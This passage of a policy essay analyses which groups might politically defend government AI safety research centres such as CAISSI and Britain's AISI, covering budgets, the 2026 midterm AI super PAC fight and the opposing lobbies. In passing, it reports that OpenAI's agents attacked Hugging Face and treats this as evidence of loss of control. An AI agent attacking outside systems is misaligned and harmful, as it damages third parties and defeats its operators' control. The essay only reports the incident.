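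Some of this influence was probably good for AHRQ. Any taxpayer might ask Porter's question, and research that nobody uses is hard to justify. But the agency also placated its opponents by giving up the guidelines that had angered them. This was more serious, because the guidelines were the part of its work most likely to contradict an organised group.

Among groups with money and staff in Washington or London, the AI companies are the obvious defenders of AI safety research. *Agency Clientele Relationships* summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's argument that producers give a regulator more political support than consumers do, because they are easier to organise and have more at stake. Pierson adds that a government becomes easier to influence when its policy depends on information and skilled people that a private group controls. Both points apply to AISI, which relies on the companies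 for access to unreleased models.

### Four questions to ask

The people designing a programme, or trying to save one, can use these cases to ask four questions.

1. Who gains visibly? Name the people who would notice within a month if the money stopped. If the only answer is "the public", the programme needs to produce something that particular people use, such as a test, a dataset or trained graduates.

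2. Who is organised? Look for groups with staff, members they can contact and a record of spending effort on a budget fight. OTA had admirers in both parties, but none of them could fill a senator's postbag as Ann Landers did.

3. Who is harmed? Include those who lose money indirectly. For years Congress funded AHRQ by taking a small share of other health agencies' budgets, and supporters of those agencies kept trying to stop it. A useful finding can also do harm, as the back surgeons discovered, so the list should cover whoever would lose if the research succeeded.

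4. What do the defenders want in return? More money for the same work is a fairly safe request. A say over topics, or over what the programme publishes, is more dangerous if the defender could lose from a finding. Officials should decide which results they would publish at the cost of an ally's support, and put that in writing before they need the ally.

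## Who would defend government-coordinated AI safety research today?

Leading members of both parties and the White House science adviser want to give CAISI more than its $10m a year, but Congress has kept its funding at that level for three years running. The centre is a useful test case for political support because many people favour it, but few of them have yet spent much effort or money on its behalf.

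### A unanimous vote for $20m

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for H.R. 9363, a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20m a year from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2032, or $120m in all. Obernolte called the figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100m a year. FedScoop reports that the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure, and that its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment. Obernolte withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

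Babin said he did not want the funding level to undermine the bill's progress. The committee kept its vote unanimous partly by putting off a decision on higher funding. In July, the week OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Obernolte said the centre would eventually need closer to $100m a year, but even that incident did not lead to a vote on the larger sum.

H.R. 9363 would authorise this money but not appropriate it. For fiscal 2026, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55m on AI research and measurement and "up to" $10m on the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ. NIST could therefore spend less than $10m on the centre and still follow its instructions.

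Congress has not finished the fiscal 2027 budget. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version by 32 votes to 28 in May, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). That bill provides $725m for NIST's research programmes, according to the committee's Democrats. The Senate version gives NIST $1.1bn. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, has no separate figure for CAISSI, and the committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* justifies AI research mainly as a way to make America more competitive. In mid-November the Senate committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not said when it would debate its bills, and a stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December, according to The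 Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Such laws usually continue the previous year's spending, so CAISSI is probably still running on about $10m a year.

Raising the centre's budget to $100m would cost another $90m, about 0.1 per cent of the $81.1bn in the Senate bill but 8 per cent of what the bill gives NIST. Unless Congress also increased NIST's total budget, the money would have to come from NIST's other laboratories, whose users would object. Supporters therefore need that increase, which is harder to get than expressions of support for AI safety.

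Obernolte has one more chance this year. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, says House Republicans hope to pass the broader AI bill he drafted with Lori Trahan, which includes the $100m a year, before the new Congress meets on 3 January. That would be remarkably fast for a bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate. Any bill not passed by 3 January, including H.R. 9363, will lapse.

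### What the public wants, and how much it cares

The public favors AI safety, at least in surveys. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, with quotas for age, gender and education and at least 2,000 people in each country. Respondents were asked "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, respondents in every country clearly agreed, and agreement was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States.

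People tend to agree with statements in surveys, so the second part of the study is more useful. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for AI in the workplace, policing or war. The proposals differed in whether they prioritised safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they worked nationally or internationally. People chose the safety proposals roughly 56 per cent of the time and the innovation ones roughly 44 per cent. That gap of about 12 percentage points was about four times as large as the gaps on the other two choices. It appeared in every country, though in China it was too small to rule out chance.

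Left-wing and right-wing respondents had similar preferences, which is encouraging for a programme that has to survive changes of government. Respondents with good educations, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than others did, and ministers and legislators probably spend more of their time with people like these.

However, Lundgren and Tallberg asked about regulation, and a person can want strict rules without wanting to pay for a research institute. Respondents also did not have to weigh AI safety against hospitals or lower taxes.

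In NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 US midterms, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). In polling cited by Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice. But HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reported days before the vote that polls did not show AI ranking high among the issues that decide people's votes. Both findings could be right, because a voter who is asked directly about AI may call it a major factor but still put prices and health care above it in a list.

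The 56 per cent also includes people who care only about data centres. Forty-three cities voted to restrict them, and someone worried about a data centre's effect on the local electricity bill gains nothing from a better test for deception in AI models. Voters might well punish a politician who seemed too close to AI companies, but there is no sign that they would notice a cut to CAISSI.

### The campaign money

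Two groups of campaign committees fought over AI policy in the 2026 American elections, mainly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The figures below come from NDTV Profit.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter oversight of AI | Light federal regulation |
| Backers include | Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other safety advocates | The investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
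| Spending | More than $63m, by its own count | At least $54m |
| Candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled |
| Alex Bores's primary | $15m for him | $8m against him |

Leading the Future's candidates won more often mainly because it picked safer seats. Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated from official filings that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. They had put $50.7m into the primaries, and $21.3m of that into the Democratic primary in New York where Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, was a candidate. (NDTV Profit's figures for that race add up to $23m.)

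Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had been the expected nominee from the start, as the policy writer Leicht points out in *The Flood*. The money may therefore have changed very little, even though the result looks like a victory for Leading the Future. That group spent about half as much as its rival, Public First, which put almost a quarter of its total into the race.

Leading the Future had its own expensive failure in South Carolina, where it and a closely linked committee supported the Republican senator Darline Graham. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the race as the AI committees' biggest general-election bet. Estimates of their spending run from $4.1m to the $4.8m reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Graham lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier. Brad Carson,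 who runs Public First with a former Republican congressman, called the election results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News) reports that several Republicans his side had supported also lost.

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and neither network's money explains that wider result. Voters had many reasons to turn against the party in power. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445m, nearly four times as much as the two AI networks together, and many of the candidates he supported lost too.

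Public First's most useful gain may be two new members of the House, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws. In a budget negotiation, a member who already knows what an AI evaluation is could help CAISSI more than another advertisement could. But the two networks mainly disagree about whether federal AI law should override state law, so a candidate could take money from either without promising anything about the centre's budget.

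### AI companies and their customers

AI companies have publicly supported CAISSI. OpenAI asked for more funding and support for it, according to 24 Ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë në Shtëpinë*, an Albanian account of an Associated Press report. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president was paying for a campaign against strict regulation. The two positions are compatible, because a federal centre that tests models under voluntary agreements is about the lightest oversight a government can offer. Companies find it especially attractive if it comes with relief from state laws, as OpenAI proposed in 2025.

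Anthropic has given money to support stricter rules. Amodei gave $1m to Public First's election network, and the company gave millions of dollars to a related non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections, according to Sledge. But Anthropic is an awkward ally for CAISSI. The White House has already removed one of the centre's directors, apparently because he used to work at Anthropic, and officials could become more suspicious of the centre if the company visibly campaigned for its budget.

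Companies are well organised and would be good at defending the programme. In return, they would probably want a single federal tester instead of fifty state regulators, early warning of what the tests find, and some say over what the centre publishes. It would be reasonable to negotiate over the single tester, but giving companies a say over publication would make the centre much less useful to everyone else.

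Firms that buy AI have a more straightforward interest in knowing whether it works. After the election, the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, published a plan calling for compulsory incident reports, government power to halt the release of catastrophically risky models, and rules on who is liable for harm (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). None of these proposals is a request for research money, and banks, hospitals and insurers have shown little public interest in CAISSI's budget.

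Liability rules could change that. At present, many losses from accidents with AI agents fall on whoever suffers them. Suppose instead that an insurer covers 1,000 companies against such accidents, and each accident costs $1m. If each company has a 1 per cent chance of an accident in a year, the insurer should expect to pay $10m, but if the chance is 3 per cent, it should expect to pay $30m. An insurer that cannot tell which figure is right may lose a lot by guessing, so it has good reason to want public research on how often agents fail.

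### The security agencies

Security agencies may be the most effective defenders in Washington. Legislators listen to them in private and rarely want to be seen cutting their budgets, so the agencies do not need to advertise. The Senate bill that funds NIST gives the FBI $11.5bn and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, $414m. The bureau's funding alone is more than forty times CAISI's budget.

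Some members of Congress also support work these agencies care about. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First backed, has introduced legislation on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. In November, House members from both parties founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to call on contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies when an AI system goes wrong. Lau and colleagues report that it already has more than two dozen members.

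Security agencies would want secrecy and control in return for their support, as cryptographers found in the 1970s. They need tests of whether a model can break into a power station or help to build a weapon. They have less use for open research on why models deceive the people who train them, since rival countries would also see the results. If security agencies became the main defenders of American safety research, the testing would probably survive, but the university grants might not.

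### Researchers, employees and philanthropies

Scientific societies know how to lobby, but they are now busy protecting the National Science Foundation (NSF). President Trump asked Congress to cut its budget by 54 per cent in fiscal 2027. The House bill gives it $7bn, about a fifth less than the year before, while the Senate bill gives it $8.8bn. The American Educational Research Association follows these numbers because its members depend on the whole budget. A new AI safety programme funded from a shrinking NSF budget would turn researchers in every other field against it.

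Shared computing has a better chance of uniting them. At the June meeting, the House science committee voted 29–0 to write the National AI Research Resource into law. Obernolte argued that advanced research should not happen only behind closed doors at large companies. The resource can benefit universities in every state, and a university notices quickly when its computing time stops. A funding bill welcomed by ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group) contained $30m for the resource, three times CAISSI's annual budget. But it is a general research facility, so defending it protects safety research only to the extent that safety researchers get to use it.

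CAISSI has some outside advocates. After the centre stopped publishing, for example, Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued that it needs nonpartisan technical experts, as Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports. This support is useful, but it comes from people who admire the centre's work. The centre makes few large grants, so hardly anyone outside government would lose a salary if it closed.

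Employees of the AI companies have power out of proportion to their numbers. After Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, OpenAI staff objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned $25m gift to the group. He had given the same amount earlier in the year, so the staff, who had no organisation or budget of their own, probably halved his total contribution.

Many of these employees will become rich when their companies list on the stock market, and Leicht expects much of that money to go into politics. Leicht also finds that they disagree about almost everything. Some want the government to take over the laboratories, while others think gradual public release is the only way to make AI safe. They may find it easier to oppose a bad policy together than to agree on a good one. Their wealth also depends on their employers' share prices, which could make some of them less keen on research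 that delays a product.

Philanthropies have paid part of the cost of public programmes, as Open Philanthropy did with the NSF in 2023. This gives officials a reason to continue a programme, because closing it means losing the private money too. Foundations could also fund policy organisations that defend such programmes, although American tax law restricts lobbying by private foundations. Leicht urges established funders to start such organisations now, before the employees' money arrives.

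But generous donors can weaken the case for public money. If ministers believe a foundation will rescue any good project, they can cut a grant programme without feeling responsible for the result. A foundation that wants government to stay involved should say in advance which costs it will not cover.

### The campaigners' priorities

Americans for Responsible Innovation is probably the campaign group best placed to defend CAISSI. Its president, Carson, who is also a leader of Public First, praised Congress's increase in NIST's funding as a sign that both parties were prioritising American leadership on AI. But the group has opposed one of the few proposals that would have given CAISSI much more money.

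That proposal was the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which combined the larger budget with a three-year override of state laws on how companies build AI models. Americans for Responsible Innovation rejected this trade and ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht, who liked the draft, complains that the advertisements ignored the draft's safety measures and linked the override of state laws to murders and school shootings.

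The group had reasonable grounds for opposing a federal override of state laws, even in return for stronger federal oversight of the most advanced models. The state laws already existed, whereas Congress could have cut the centre's new budget a year after overriding them. The group also had to oppose the override to keep its allies together, because they included trade unions and child-safety campaigners, many of whom care more about state laws than about testing for catastrophic risks.

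The groups most likely to defend CAISSI therefore have other priorities. Campaigners care most about state laws, which companies want removed. Both sides might support the centre's budget in a separate bill, but they will use it as a bargaining chip in a larger deal. That is a good argument for low-profile, separate legislation like H.R. 9363, even at $20m a year.

### Britain, and what a new name does

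AISI and CAISSI have both survived a change of government, though CAISSI did so with much less money. Conservative ministers founded AISI, and Labour kept it and increased its funding after winning the July 2024 general election. No opposition party seems to have campaigned to abolish AISI.

Some of the difference comes from how the two countries make budgets. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can normally fund whatever its ministers agree on. In the United States, the House, the Senate and the president must all accept a spending bill, and any of them can hold up a small item for reasons unrelated to it. The British system can also end a programme quickly. AISI is part of a ministry and has no founding law, so a minister could close it without asking Parliament.

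AISI also hired a large technical staff and funded researchers outside government, so more people would notice its loss. It gives British ministers some influence over American companies that they could not easily get otherwise. Lobbying by techUK helped too. Even so, Britain has been an easy test, because both main parties already liked the institute. A harder test would be a party taking office after promising to scrap it.

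Both countries dropped the word "safety" in 2025, with different results.

| New name | Money afterwards | Work afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Rose in 2025 and again in 2026 | Kept severe risks, set aside bias and free speech |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 | Stayed at $10m a year | Kept testing models, with a stronger commercial emphasis |
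| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, 2026 | No increase by late November | Published no reports, but had stopped in June under its previous name |

Renaming a body does not seem to increase its funding, since AISI's grew and the American centre's did not. But it may have helped the American centre survive. The Trump administration could have closed a body founded by President Biden, and the new name let officials keep it while claiming to have changed its purpose. Nobody can know whether they would have closed it without the new name.

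Renaming coincided with changes to less central parts of the work, mainly the retreat from bias and fairness. The largest loss, the end of CAISSI's public reports, came from an order by White House officials and had nothing to do with its name. An institute's budget, list of tasks and publications are better evidence than its name of whether it still does the same job.

H.R. 9363 would give the centre a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. If the bill passes, the name will be set by statute, so the next administration will need Congress to change it.

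### The opponents

Some opponents think advocates exaggerate the risks. The leaders of Leading the Future said in January 2026 that "lawmakers can’t afford to be distracted by demagoguery", according to HR NEWS. This view deserves a serious answer, because an institute whose job is to find dangers, and whose budget grows when it does, has little reason to announce that a model is harmless. Some of its staff will also have joined because they already feared a catastrophe.

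The attack on Hugging Face makes it hard to claim that loss of control is imaginary, but it does not show that worse is coming. The best protection against exaggeration is to publish every test, including those that find nothing, and to state in advance what result would be reassuring. Sceptics should want this more than anybody, because it would give them evidence if they are right, so they should be unhappy that CAISSI has stopped publishing.

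Other opponents fear, with good reason, that research will lead to regulation. Obernolte also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI that he and Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party, according to his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). According to BillTrack50's summary of the bill, licensed private verifiers would assess the largest developers, and the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders restricting or suspending a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that helps CAISSI design a test could later find that test among its own licence conditions.

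A government can't honestly tell these companies that research will never inform a rule. But it could reassure them by keeping research grants in a body with no power to punish anyone, such as the NSF, and by letting companies see and criticise a test before it has legal force. Rules based on bad tests would also hurt companies, so they benefit somewhat from the research even if they dislike the rules it leads to.

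To people who want binding rules now, research programmes look like a way to avoid legislating, as the White House Accord does. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute in New York, has warned that letting laboratories police their own models weakens independent checks, 24 Ore reports. If Congress gave CAISSI $100m and did nothing else, many members would tell voters they had dealt with AI. The suspicion is reasonable, but cutting the research would not produce binding rules any sooner. These critics could instead ask for deadlines after which a test CAISSI develops becomes compulsory unless Congress votes against it.

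### Could the money harden party lines?

Leicht worries that large amounts of political money will turn AI safety into a partisan issue. In Leicht's account, most of the money will go to a few well-connected groups, because only they are ready to spend it. Opponents can then equate "AI safety" with those groups and raise money against them. Each side has to attack whomever the other supports, as happened to Bores, so cautious candidates say nothing about AI. Leicht adds that congressional leaders were already encouraging members not to take a position.

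Some events since the election fit this prediction. Democrats campaigned against technology companies and won, so they have less reason to work with Republicans on the subject. Politico reported in November that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. If Trahan and Obernolte stop working together, CAISSI will lose the partnership that has done most to raise its proposed budget.

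But the money has not followed party lines very closely. Both networks supported candidates from both parties, and the new House caucus has two Democratic leaders and one Republican. Leading the Future spent more than $2m to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, but he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. NDTV Profit quotes a former Biden adviser who thinks members of Congress now fear voters more than they fear AI money. The election and local anger over data centres may do more to divide the parties than the committees' advertisements.

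Leicht proposes spreading the money over many organisations with different politics, so that a conservative who cares about national security and a left-wing critic of big companies can each support safety for their own reasons. This would probably reduce the risk of a two-sided fight, but the same senator would also hear contradictory arguments from different groups. The approach seems better suited to research than to regulation, because people who disagree about state laws, liability and corporate power can all accept that somebody should test whether a monitor works.

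Republicans will still be able to block most legislation after January, because the 56 Democratic senators are four short of the 60 votes it needs, and the president can veto what passes. A large AI bill could easily fail, but a budget line of $20m or even $100m can pass inside a much larger spending bill that both parties need, provided that a few senior members of each party support it and it hasn't drawn enough attention to start a fight.
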